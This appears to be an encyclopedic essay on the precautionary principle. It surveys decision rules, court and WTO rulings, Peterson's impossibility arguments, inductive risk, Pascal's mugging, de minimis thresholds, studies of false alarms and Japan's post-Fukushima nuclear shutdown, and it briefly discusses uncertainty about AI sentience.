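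| | Treatment saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, the choice is to do nothing, because −12 is better than −17. A rival rule, minimax regret, compares how far each choice could fall short of the best choice in the same circumstances. Doing nothing could fall short by 7, if the treatment would have saved the lake, whereas adding the chemical could fall short by at most 5, so the choice under this rule is treatment. Economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke think minimax regret is a better basis for precaution because it takes account of lost benefits.

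Gardiner could stay out of this dispute, since the lake may die whatever anyone does and maximin can't guarantee an acceptable minimum. But Steel thinks Gardiner's conditions avoid trouble by selecting easy cases. With the food dye, for example, minimax regret also favours the old dye, because the most anyone could regret is missing a gain of 2. Several rules agree when precaution requires little sacrifice and is sure to prevent disaster, so these cases give little guidance about harder ones. Gardiner would reply that some important disputes fit his conditions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks people who argue about climate change are really arguing over whether his conditions hold, including which outcomes are unacceptable.

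### Applying the same test to the remedy

Another possible answer to the paralysis objection is to set a fixed minimum of evidence, below which people may ignore a threat. Steel objects that the remedy might also do harm, and that the evidence for this harm might meet the same minimum. The principle would then support both using the remedy and avoiding it. This happens in Sunstein's better examples, such as a nuclear ban that leads a country to burn more coal.

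Another philosopher of risk, Per Sandin, suggests judging precautions in a context that makes one danger salient. For instance, doctors give antibiotics before surgery to prevent infection, and Sandin thinks this is still a precaution even if it helps resistant bacteria spread. Steel replies that nobody deciding how to prescribe antibiotics should ignore resistance. Ignoring it would confirm Sunstein's suspicion that precaution looks coherent only to people who notice one danger at a time.

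Steel proposes instead to let the three parts of the principle vary from case to case, subject to a requirement of proportionality. He divides this into two rules:

- **Consistency:** the version of the principle that justifies a remedy must not also recommend against that remedy.
- **Efficiency:** among the remedies that pass the consistency test, people should prefer the less costly.

Under the rule "If an energy source could possibly cause a disaster, ban it," nuclear power should be banned. But if the country would replace its reactors with coal plants, and warming from coal could also cause a disaster, the same rule prohibits the replacement, so the ban fails the consistency test. A legislator could instead try stricter safety rules for reactors, or gradually replace them with sources that do not meet the same damage and knowledge conditions. If several of these remedies pass the test,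 efficiency is a reason to choose the cheapest.

Steel applies the test to war as well. If every version of the principle that recommended invading Iraq in 2003 would also have counted against the invasion, nobody could justify the invasion as a precaution.

In practice, applying the principle consistently requires people to compare the evidence on both sides. A legislator who wants to cut emissions can choose a knowledge condition that global warming meets and Manson's story about a depression and a nuclear war does not, because the evidence for warming is much better. If the evidence for the two dangers were equally good and the dangers equally bad, no such condition would separate them, and the principle would support only a milder remedy, or none. Steel's proposal answers the charge of incoherence, but it requires the comparison between risks that Sunstein asked for.

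### How courts and trade bodies draw the line

Courts have had to decide how much evidence of danger a government needs to justify a restriction. In a 2000 communication, the European Commission separated the decision to act from the decision about how to act. The principle may apply if the science is "insufficient, inconclusive, or uncertain" and there are signs that the effects may be dangerous and inconsistent with the chosen level of protection. Officials must then weigh the interests at stake and consider alternative measures.

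Pfizer challenged this approach in court after the European Union banned one of the company's antibiotics as an additive in animal feed. Regulators feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and that the resistance would pass to people. The EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban on 11 September 2002, according to the court's press release, carried in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002). UNEP, the UN's environment programme, records that the court rejected all of Pfizer's claims, including complaints about the risk assessment and the use of the precautionary principle.

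*Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the case law, quotes the court's statement that a risk assessment need not supply "conclusive scientific evidence" that the risk is real. But a government may not base a preventive measure on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk", founded on scientifically unverified conjecture. The court used the same reasoning in a case brought by another company, Alpharma.

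The World Trade Organization considered a similar question when the United States and Canada challenged the European Community's ban on meat from cattle treated with any of six hormones. According to the National Agricultural Law Center, the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health allows a government to base a measure on a risk assessment, or to act provisionally when there is too little evidence to carry one out.

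In January 1998, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled in *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* that the ban broke the rules because the European Community had not based it on a risk assessment. To meet this requirement, the Community had to show a rational relationship between the ban and a risk assessment. Writers on precaution mostly cite the ruling for setting aside theoretical uncertainty, the doubt that remains about every substance because science can never show that it will not harm anyone. The European Commission still welcomed the outcome because the Appellate Body had reversed two of an earlier panel's three conclusions against the ban.

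In both disputes the judges required more than conjecture but less than certainty, and they upheld the antibiotic ban but not the hormone ban. The knowledge condition therefore had a real effect, and the quality of the assessment mattered.

Under the European test, according to *Precautionary Principle*, a government can invoke the principle only after an assessment of "the degree of probability" of harm and of its seriousness. This creates some tension, because people mostly want a precautionary principle when they cannot work out a probability. The EU court eased this difficulty by accepting inconclusive evidence, while the WTO agreement allows provisional measures.

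### Three cases compared

Applying the wordings to the same three cases makes their differences easier to see. The first is a sweetener that has passed long studies in animals and people. The second is the untested food dye that resembles a carcinogen and has a safe alternative. The third is a claim that the sweetener might somehow start a war, perhaps by ruining a sugar-exporting country whose government then attacks a neighbour.

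| Wording | Well-tested sweetener | Untested dye resembling a carcinogen | "The sweetener might start a war" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare possibility of catastrophe | Precaution required | Precaution required | Precaution required |
| Rio, extended from the environment to health | No evident threat | Uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures | Probably not a threat, though the text does not define one |
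| Resnik | No plausible threat | Reasonable measures, such as testing before sale | Not plausible |
| Gardiner | No realistic catastrophe | Keep the old dye | Not realistic |
| Steel, requiring some scientific evidence | No remedy | Use the old dye, provided the same rule does not condemn it | No remedy |
| EU court | No basis for a ban | Restriction possible after a risk assessment | Purely hypothetical |
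| WTO rules | No basis for a ban | Provisional restriction possible | Theoretical uncertainty at most |

If the mere possibility of harm is enough to justify precaution, the answer is the same in every case. The qualified wordings treat the dye differently from the war story because a chemical resemblance is evidence of harm, though far from proof. They also do not restrict the well-tested sweetener.

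Most of these wordings could allow the sale of a new substance that resembles nothing dangerous, because if nobody has tested it, there may be no scientific argument that it is harmful. Its manufacturer would then have the same reason not to look for harm that Ethyl had. Laws on new drugs avoid this problem by requiring tests of every new drug, including those nobody suspects. A regulator can combine the two approaches by requiring basic tests of every new substance and reserving bans for those that arouse specific suspicion.

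### Is precaution incoherent?

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson published an argument that no precautionary principle can be a rational rule for choosing between actions. Sunstein had argued that precaution forbids everything. Peterson's claim was that it conflicts with other requirements of rational choice, and he offered mathematical proofs. Boyer-Kassem sets out the more powerful one, which shows that nobody can accept all of these conditions:

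- **Precaution:** If one act is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, people should prefer the other, provided that the fatal outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely.
- **The Archimedean condition:** If an act's non-fatal outcomes become less favourable, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.
- **Dominance:** If one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, people do not prefer the other.
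- **Total order:** People can put all the acts in a consistent ranking.

"Fatal" here means only that an outcome is bad enough to trigger the principle. Peterson deliberately made his condition of precaution weak, and he thought any supporter of a precautionary principle would have to accept it.

A pair of gambles that Boyer-Kassem uses to illustrate the Archimedean condition also shows where the conflict comes from:

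| Payoff | +10 | +5 | −5 | −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original gamble | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Modified gamble | 15% | 35% | 35% | 15% |

Suppose that only the −10 outcome is fatal. The modified gamble has a smaller chance of both the best payoff and the fatal one. Both gambles are worth 0 on average, so they are equally good under the Archimedean condition. But the condition of precaution requires preferring the modified gamble, because its chance of the fatal outcome is much lower, at 15 per cent rather than 25. No one can satisfy both conditions, since that would mean preferring one gamble while being indifferent between the two.

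#### Boyer-Kassem's reply

Boyer-Kassem accepts that the proof is valid but rejects its premises. He objects first that Peterson assumes people can list all the possible outcomes, while some writers think precaution matters most when they can't. Andrew Stirling and David Gee, for example, cite the damage chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer, an effect that earlier assessments had not included.

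He objects that the Archimedean condition rules out precaution from the start. Peterson's version of the principle rests on the idea that some outcomes are so bad that no benefit can compensate for the risk. Under the condition, benefits and fatal risks can always balance, so it is unsurprising that the two conflict.

Boyer-Kassem also thinks that Peterson has misdescribed precaution, because the formal version of Peterson's condition takes into account only the single most likely fatal outcome of each act. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a leak at a nuclear plant can be repaired in two ways. Method Y kills the repair team in one possible situation, which has a 20 per cent chance of occurring. Method X kills them in five other situations, each with a chance of about 10 per cent. Under Peterson's condition, X is preferable because 10 is less than 20, although the team's total chance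 of dying is about 50 per cent with X and only 20 per cent with Y. If the five situations were described as one, Y would become preferable, even though nothing about the plant had changed.

#### A more general version of the proof

In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, the philosopher Rush Stewart (2024) repairs much of Peterson's argument. He assumes only that people can say which options in a set are acceptable, not that they can compare all the probabilities or rank all the options. His condition of precaution covers acts with just one catastrophic outcome each, which seems to avoid the trouble over the nuclear leak. He also allows the list of outcomes to be vague and provisional, and doubts that any precautionary principle could be useful without some idea of what might happen.

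Instead of the Archimedean condition, Stewart needs only one case in which two options have the same possible outcomes, one of them catastrophic, and the option with the sufficiently higher chance of catastrophe is still acceptable. Such a case directly contradicts the condition of precaution. It also requires no exact balancing, which answers Steel's objection that nobody could say, without being arbitrary, exactly how much extra risk would offset a benefit.

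Stewart also strengthens Peterson's other proof, which concerns a principle under which two acts with the same chance of catastrophe are both acceptable. If one act also has a better chance of a good ordinary outcome, any sensible person will choose it, so the principle fails. A supporter of precaution can easily avoid this problem by using ordinary benefits to break ties, as Stewart recognises in a footnote.

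The conflict with trade-offs is more serious, but it matters only to people who hold that a noticeably higher chance of catastrophe always makes an option unacceptable. The Rio wording doesn't imply this, because it lets a government decline a measure that is not cost-effective. Resnik requires only reasonable measures, Gardiner's rule applies only when the possible gains matter little, and Steel's efficiency rule takes account of cost. Peterson thought every precautionary principle had to include his condition. These wordings seem to be counterexamples, but as a result they no longer put safety first in every case.

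Stewart sketches another way to combine the two kinds of reasoning by applying them in turn. People first keep every option that has the highest expected value under at least one reasonable estimate of the probabilities, and then use a second rule, which can be precautionary, to choose among them. With the payoffs for the food dye, the new dye has the higher expected value if its chance of causing cancer is below about 0.2 per cent. If reasonable estimates run from 0.01 to 1 per cent, both dyes pass the first stage, and people using a precautionary rule then choose the old one. If every reasonable estimate is below 0.1 per cent, only the new dye passes, so the second rule is not needed.

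### How much evidence for how much harm

Carter and Peterson raise two puzzles about the knowledge condition. One is whether the strength of evidence required should depend on the size of the harm. They imagine having evidence that an experimental nuclear reactor will melt down, in one case killing ten people and in another ten billion. It would be absurd to demand equally strong evidence in both cases before taking precautions, so the standard of evidence must fall as the harm grows.

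They think this solution creates a new difficulty, because developers and environmentalists will disagree about how bad a given harm is, and someone must decide whose view sets the standard of evidence. Giving everyone's interests equal weight doesn't help, they argue, because entrenched interests would keep the average judgement, and therefore the standard, much the same even when the actual damage was very different.

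The philosopher Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen replies that every rule that weighs costs and values requires a decision about whose interests count. Societies usually make that decision through politics, and nobody treats the need for it as an objection to the rules themselves. Carter and Peterson answer that their puzzle is about how to formulate the principle, not just how to apply it. Steglich-Petersen seems to have the stronger argument. Developers and environmentalists may disagree about whether ten deaths are acceptable in return for a reactor, but both would rate ten billion deaths as far worse, so the average of their ratings would change a great deal.

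The other puzzle concerns the *de minimis* threshold, a probability below which people ignore a danger however large the harm would be. Suppose a scientist estimates that a substance has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing cancer but is only 50 per cent sure of the estimate. If a regulator multiplies the two numbers, the danger falls to one in two billion, so the scientist's doubt makes the substance look safer. If the regulator instead multiplies the 50 per cent by the probability that the substance is *safe*, the result is only about a 50 per cent chance of safety, so the doubt counts against the substance.

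Steglich-Petersen defends the second calculation on the grounds that many precautionary principles require the proponent to prove safety. Carter and Peterson reply that a burden of proof determines who must supply the information, not how to combine probabilities. They are right, but neither multiplication is correct. Multiplying by the probability of danger assumes that the substance is certainly harmless if the estimate is wrong, and multiplying by the probability of safety assumes that it is certainly harmful. A correct calculation also needs the probability of harm if the estimate is wrong.

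Steglich-Petersen illustrates the same point with someone in Baltimore who reads a forecast of thunderstorms and then suspects it was for Chicago. The doubt alone doesn't make storms in Baltimore more or less likely. In the case of the substance, suppose the scientist is 90 per cent sure of the one-in-a-billion estimate, and the chance of cancer would be 1 in 1,000 if the estimate were wrong. The overall chance of cancer is then about 1 in 10,000, almost all of it from the possibility of a mistake. A tiny estimate therefore puts a danger below the threshold only if the estimate is very reliable.

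### When nobody can tell whether a threshold is met

This calculation requires a reasonable guess about what happens if the experts are wrong, and sometimes nobody has one. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (McClelland, 2026) discusses such a case. In McClelland's view, an AI system would deserve moral consideration if it were sentient, that is, if it had conscious experiences that felt good or bad. Some philosophers recommend low-cost protections for any system with a significant probability of sentience. Jonathan Birch, for example, suggests acting on a chance of sentience that it would be "irresponsible to ignore".

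McClelland objects that people may be unable to tell whether a system has reached the threshold. Researchers disagree about which features indicate consciousness, how much weight to give each one, and whether signs of consciousness in animals are also evidence of it in machines. If the threshold were 10 per cent and defensible estimates ran from 1 to 40 per cent, people could not use the rule to decide what to do. McClelland doubts that better measurements will solve this soon, because he thinks consciousness is unusually hard to study scientifically.

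One response is to treat the threshold as met whenever some defensible estimate exceeds it. That is tolerable if the remedy imposes little burden, but it makes precaution easiest to trigger where people know least, which moves the standard back towards a bare possibility of harm. A graded remedy, in which protections increase gradually with the evidence, may work better. A small error about the probability then leads to slightly too much or too little protection, and no single boundary matters so much. Grading helps less when the estimates are as far apart as 1 and 40 per cent.

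McClelland proposes that researchers instead ask whether a system has states that *would* feel good or bad if it were conscious, a question they have a better chance of answering. If it has none, they can conclude that it is not sentient without settling whether it is conscious. He compares this with asking whether sharks experience colour. Sharks lack the cells needed to distinguish colours, so they do not experience colour, whether or not they are conscious.

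He concedes that judgements about such states will also be uncertain, but he expects ordinary research to reduce this uncertainty. Toxicologists do something similar when they test whether a new chemical damages DNA in cells, long before they could learn whether it causes cancer in people. Such a substitute test is useful only if its result is closely connected with the harm. A chemical can cause cancer without damaging DNA directly, so finding no DNA damage removes one reason for concern but leaves others.

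## The view that both mistakes should be weighed by probability and cost

Supporters of the weighing view place no special burden on either side and think it is wrong to demand proof of either danger or safety. They would compare how likely each of two mistakes is and how bad its consequences would be. The two mistakes are a false alarm, which restricts something harmless, and a missed warning, which permits something harmful. Drivers, for example, insure their cars without proof that they will crash, because the premium is small compared with what a crash might cost.

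### The simplest rule

Suppose a precaution costs *C*. Without it, a danger that has probability *p* of being real would cause a loss *L*, and the precaution would prevent the whole loss. Anyone who takes the precaution pays *C* whatever happens. Anyone who goes without loses *L* if the danger is real and nothing if it isn't, which is an expected loss of *p* × *L*. The precaution is worth taking when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or in other words when

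*p* > *C*/*L*.

If the precaution costs 1 and the loss would be 1,000, the threshold is 1/1,000, or 0.1 per cent:

| | Danger is real | Danger is not real | Expected loss if *p* is 1% | Expected loss if *p* is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Go without | 1,000 | 0 | 10 | 0.1 |

Suppose a precaution costs 1 and would prevent a harm that costs 1,000. A false alarm then wastes 1, while a missed warning costs 999 more than the precaution would have. The precaution is worth taking if the chance of harm is above 0.1 per cent. Somebody who is 99 per cent sure that the danger isn't real should therefore still take it, because the remaining 1 per cent chance is ten times that threshold.

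The rule doesn't always lead to precaution. If the precaution costs 900 and the loss would be 1,000, it is worth taking only if the danger is more than 90 per cent likely. A regulator might therefore want much better evidence of harm before withdrawing a valuable medicine than before adding a warning to its label.

Precautions rarely prevent the whole loss. If one prevents only a fifth of it, the threshold is five times as high. If a precaution would prevent the whole loss but has a probability *q* of causing an equally large one, as in Sunstein's examples of risks on both sides, it is worth taking only when (*p* − *q*) × *L* is greater than *C*. The choice is also seldom between one precaution and nothing. The US National Academies say that distinguishing two kinds of error is useful for showing why people should balance the costs of each, but caution that actual problems are generally less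 clear-cut.

#### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. Hansen and Tickner report in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that the 1957 flu pandemic had cost the United States $7 billion and the 1968 pandemic $3.9 billion.

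If the vaccine would have prevented a loss of $3.9 billion, the programme was worth its price as long as a pandemic was more than about 3.5 per cent likely. For a loss of $7 billion, the threshold is about 1.9 per cent. Officials had reason to think the chance was higher, because no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. But when researchers in England gave the virus to six volunteers, only four developed even minor symptoms.

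The pandemic never came. The government suspended the programme after reports linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, when only 40 million of about 200 million Americans had been vaccinated. Lawsuits roughly doubled the cost. If the vaccine could have prevented only a fifth of the loss, the threshold was between 10 and 17 per cent even at the original price. How good the decision looks therefore depends on how much of the programme's trouble officials should have foreseen. The absence of a pandemic doesn't settle whether the decision was right, since a precaution against a 20 per cent chance of disaster will turn out to be unnecessary four times out of five.

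One government adviser suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. Others thought distribution would take too long. In 1957, doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before massive outbreaks began. On the weighing view, storage was a third option to be weighed by probability and loss. It would have avoided some of the side effects but prevented less of the loss if the flu had come back.

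#### When to pay for a test first

A regulator can use the same arithmetic to decide when to investigate before acting. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 1,000, and the danger has a 1 per cent chance of being real. If a study costing 0.1 could show for certain whether the danger is real, the regulator could run the study first and take the precaution only if it is. The expected cost would be 0.1 + (0.01 × 1) = 0.11, instead of 1 for taking the precaution straight away.

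This calculation assumes that no harm occurs during the study. If there were even a 0.1 per cent chance of suffering the full loss in that time, the expected loss from waiting would about equal the cost of the precaution, even before adding the cost of the study. Someone who holds the weighing view can therefore favour testing drugs before sale without any presumption against new drugs, because the test costs little compared with the possible harm and patients are not exposed while it runs.

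#### Where the numbers come from

The rule requires only a judgement about whether *p* is above or below *C*/*L*, so the common objection that nobody knows *p* doesn't always apply. If the threshold is 0.1 per cent and every reasonable estimate is between 1 and 20 per cent, the disagreement about *p* doesn't affect the decision. If the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, the rule can't settle the decision until somebody narrows them.

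Another objection is that *C* and *L* are totals, so the rule does not account for who bears them. Ethyl would have borne much of the cost of a ban on leaded petrol, while the harm fell on people who had never agreed to breathe lead. A supporter of weighing can give more weight to harm to people who have not consented, which lowers the threshold. But then *L* is partly a moral judgement, so two people with the same scientific evidence may set different thresholds.

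### Inductive risk

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that how much evidence a scientist should want before accepting that a chemical is harmless depends partly on how serious a mistake would be. No amount of evidence makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought people should want much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

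The *C*/*L* rule quantifies Rudner's point. If selling a poisonous drug would be 1,000 times as bad as withholding a safe one, the seller should be about 99.9 per cent sure that the drug is safe. If selling a faulty buckle is only twice as bad as throwing away a good one, the seller need only be about 67 per cent sure that the buckle is good.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. This division of labour suits the weighing view, since scientists would supply *p* and the public or its representatives would supply *C* and *L*.

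Heather Douglas, another philosopher of science, argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that the division cannot be so sharp, because scientists must make choices that risk error before they have a probability to report. In one of her examples, pathologists studying dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, looked at slides of rats' livers and judged which contained tumours. Some slides were borderline. Counting these as tumours makes dioxins look more dangerous and a false alarm more likely, while leaving them out makes a missed warning more likely.

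Statistical conventions involve a similar choice. Researchers commonly report an effect only if chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme less than 5 per cent of the time. This limits false alarms, but the threshold is the same whether a missed warning would mean a few rashes or thousands of cancers. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* criticises some scientists for waiting for very strong evidence before they accept that an exposure causes harm.

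If Douglas is right, caution can enter the calculation twice. A pathologist might count every borderline slide as a tumour to protect the public, and a regulator who doesn't know this might then apply a low threshold to the result for the same reason. The danger would then look larger than either of them believes it is. Pathologists can largely prevent this by reporting the result with and without the borderline slides.

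### Pascal's mugging

When the possible loss is enormous, the probability needed to justify a precaution, *C*/*L*, is tiny, so even a barely believable story can justify a real sacrifice. The short dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents this as a puzzle, which Eliezer Yudkowsky had named two years earlier.

A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Pascal a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet, which holds 10 livres, the mugger will come back tomorrow with ten times that amount. Pascal thinks there is perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would keep his word. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the amount, which would make the deal worth taking at those odds. Pascal replies that the odds have changed, because the mugger is much less likely to produce 20,000 livres than 100.

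The mugger claims to have magical powers. He asks Pascal how likely it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days for it. Pascal hands over the wallet because the expected gain is 100 happy days and he gives up only one.

In the rule, *C* is 1 and the stake is 1,000 quadrillion, so the threshold is one in 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal's estimate is a hundred times as high. The arithmetic would have been the same if the mugger had threatened 1,000 quadrillion days of misery. Nothing in the story is infinite, so replacing infinite stakes with finite ones, as Rendall does for worldly catastrophes, isn't enough to avoid the problem.

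Pascal's mistake may be naming a single probability before he hears the promise. He was right to lower his estimate when the offer went from 100 livres to 20,000, and he could do the same as the number of promised happy days grows. If each tenfold increase in the promise makes it at least ten times less credible, a bigger promise never improves the deal. But it isn't obvious that the probability must always fall that fast, and somebody would have to explain why.

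Hájek and Jackson describe another reply, which resembles the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager: for each mugger who might reward Pascal for giving up his wallet, there might be one who would reward him for keeping it. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his calculations, and they discuss how far this would protect him from future muggers.

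Both replies are strongest when the story is absurd. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* sets the story in a pub and leaves out the magic. The mugger wants a free pint and argues from plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect the future of humanity. This argument is harder to dismiss by inventing an opposite story, because some of its evidence is real.

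#### Why it is hard to refuse every such gamble

Most people would rather save 1,000 lives for certain than take a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving a billion, even though the gamble saves 100,000 lives on average. Philosophers call the opposing view *fanaticism*, which holds that any chance of a finite prize, however small, is better than a sure good if the prize is large enough. Hájek and Jackson report an argument by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas that anyone who rejects this view, absurd as it sounds, must be either extremely risk-averse or inconsistent in their preferences.

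A chain of trades shows how this happens. Someone who can save 1,000 lives for certain is offered a 99.9 per cent chance of saving a million, which seems plainly better. Each further offer multiplies the number of lives by 1,000 and the probability by 0.999. (The lives have to be imaginary, since the numbers soon exceed any possible population.) After 10,000 trades, the chance of saving anybody is about 1 in 22,000. To avoid ending up there, the person must either refuse an enormous improvement at some point because of a tiny extra risk, or prefer the first option to the last even though they thought every step was an improvement.

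Small probabilities can also be worth acting on. Hájek and Jackson describe a case by Kaczmarek in which a warlord will release a medicine that could save millions of people if she gets somebody's wallet and it snows in Los Angeles next week. Handing over the wallet seems much more reasonable here than in the alley, even though snow is extremely unlikely. This may be because people understand how snow could fall on Los Angeles and have records of the weather there, while Pascal made up his figure of one in 10 quadrillion under pressure.

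### Ignoring very small probabilities

A *de minimis* threshold of, say, one in a million would let us dismiss the mugger, however much he promised or threatened. It would also save regulators the time it takes to study thousands of trivial risks.

The main difficulty is that a danger can fall above or below the threshold depending on how someone divides it. Suppose a factory in a city of a million people emits 1,000 substances, each with a 1 in 2 million chance of killing any given resident. Each risk is below a threshold of one in a million. If the risks are independent, together they give each resident about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being killed, so the factory would kill about 500 people.

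Slicing a risk into smaller ones can hide even a certain outcome. If a man is sure to die tomorrow, but equally likely to die at any second of the day, his chance of dying in any particular second is 1 in 86,400. Someone who ignored every probability below 1 in 10,000, and considered each second separately, would ignore his death. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that applying a threshold will either mean ignoring risks that nobody should ignore, such as a person's sure death, or be impossible for ordinary people with limited information.

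The obvious fix is to apply the threshold to the total risk. For the factory, this means adding up the risks from all 1,000 substances, including any that nobody has identified. But it isn't clear which risks the total should include. The factory's emissions might be negligible while those of the whole industry are not, which is the problem Judge Wright described when Ethyl wanted the EPA to consider lead from petrol alone. And if people add up all the risks in their lives, the total is never below the threshold, so they can't ignore any of them.

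Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, report that Aven and Seif defend the principle as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice". That seems right for a regulator with limited staff, who can use the threshold to decide which risks to look at first. A good regulator would drop it on learning that many small risks came from one source or that a cheap fix was available. If two ladders cost the same and only one has a one-in-a-billion chance of collapsing, the regulator has no reason to ignore the difference. Used this way, the threshold gives officials a reason to spend their time on dangers they can meaningfully estimate, though it does not solve the theoretical puzzle of the mugging.

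### The record of missed warnings

Anyone who weighs the two mistakes has reason to ask how often each has happened and how much harm it did. The best-known collection of missed warnings is *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*. The European Environment Agency published the first volume in 2001, with 14 case studies of hazards to workers, public health and the environment between 1896 and 2000, and a second in 2013. In the first volume's closing chapter, *Twelve late lessons*, the editors say they asked the author of each case study when the first credible scientific warning came and what regulators then did or failed to do.

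These histories are useful for seeing how warnings go unheeded, but the agency chose them because they ended badly, so they leave out credible warnings that turned out to be wrong. The volumes therefore do not show what share of early warnings prove correct, which one would need to know to estimate *p* for the next one. The first volume's editors noticed this gap and invited industry representatives to submit examples of unnecessary precautions, but received none that they considered suitable.

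### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner set out to fill that gap in a chapter of the second volume. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) had published an earlier version of the review as *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. The researchers searched the literature, followed up references and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from a small number of books and articles.

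They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected danger and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that danger. They took high confidence to mean 67 per cent or more. To judge the science, they looked first at reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then at reviews by national agencies, and last at individual studies.

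Counting the entries in their list gives these totals:

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Real danger | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | Measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine |
| Harmless in one respect only | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two dangers | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

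Besides swine flu, the genuine false alarms were these:

- **Saccharin.** In 1977 the United States required a warning label on this sweetener because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists now generally agree that it doesn't have this effect in people.
- **Food irradiation.** Regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon in 1968, after studies found harm in animals fed on irradiated food, and they approved no new uses for many years. Later reviews found such food safe to eat.
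- **Southern corn leaf blight.** In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture decided to plant extra maize because it expected a plant disease to destroy much of the harvest again. The disease returned but did far less damage.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced", but their review does not support such a general conclusion. It does show that critics of regulation have cited some very poor examples of false alarms, including second-hand smoke and the ozone layer. These critics had every reason to choose strong cases, so their failure to find more is some evidence against them.

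The figure of four out of 88 comes from a list of complaints, so it doesn't measure how often regulators raise false alarms. Measuring that would require a complete list of precautionary rules. The count of four could also rise, because 32 cases are uncertain. One is cyclamate, the sweetener whose ban the Hudson Institute considered a costly mistake. If all 32 substances turned out to be harmless, and regulators had restricted every one, there would be 36 false alarms.

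Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, disputes the category of real dangers as well. He argues that the original review labelled many highly uncertain risks as real although nobody had demonstrated any actual or potential harm. For example, it treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values and statistical associations as proven causes. Such criteria could hide even a large number of false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify the cases differently, and they published the whole list so that others could check it.

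False alarms are also harder to discover than missed warnings. Lead left traces in people's blood, which researchers eventually measured. If a regulator wrongly keeps a medicine off the market, nobody can identify the patients it would have saved, and the company may have no reason to keep studying it. The evidence needed for "high confidence" in its safety might never exist.

The definition also leaves out some of the harm caused by unfounded fears. After a small 1998 study suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, many British parents stopped having their children vaccinated. Large studies found no link. Hansen and Tickner exclude the case because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. That is reasonable in a review of regulation, but it means the count of four doesn't measure all of that harm.

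### Deaths after Japan's nuclear shutdown

A precaution can also do harm when the danger is real. After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, all of Japan's nuclear power stations stopped operating, and electricity companies burned fossil fuels instead. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) examines how this affected people's health.

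They treated the shutdown as a natural experiment because it raised electricity prices for reasons unrelated to people's health. They found that replacing nuclear power with fossil fuels made electricity more expensive, so people used less of it, and more of them died during very cold weather, when heating protects people. They estimated that the higher prices caused more deaths than the accident, and concluded that stopping nuclear production had probably done more harm than the accident. They published a later version as Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*.

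A study like this has to separate the effect of prices from everything else that changed after the earthquake and tsunami. The government and the electricity companies also asked people to save power, and some people may have turned down their heating for that reason. The effect of prices is still plausible, because expensive heating is well known to endanger old and poor people in winter.

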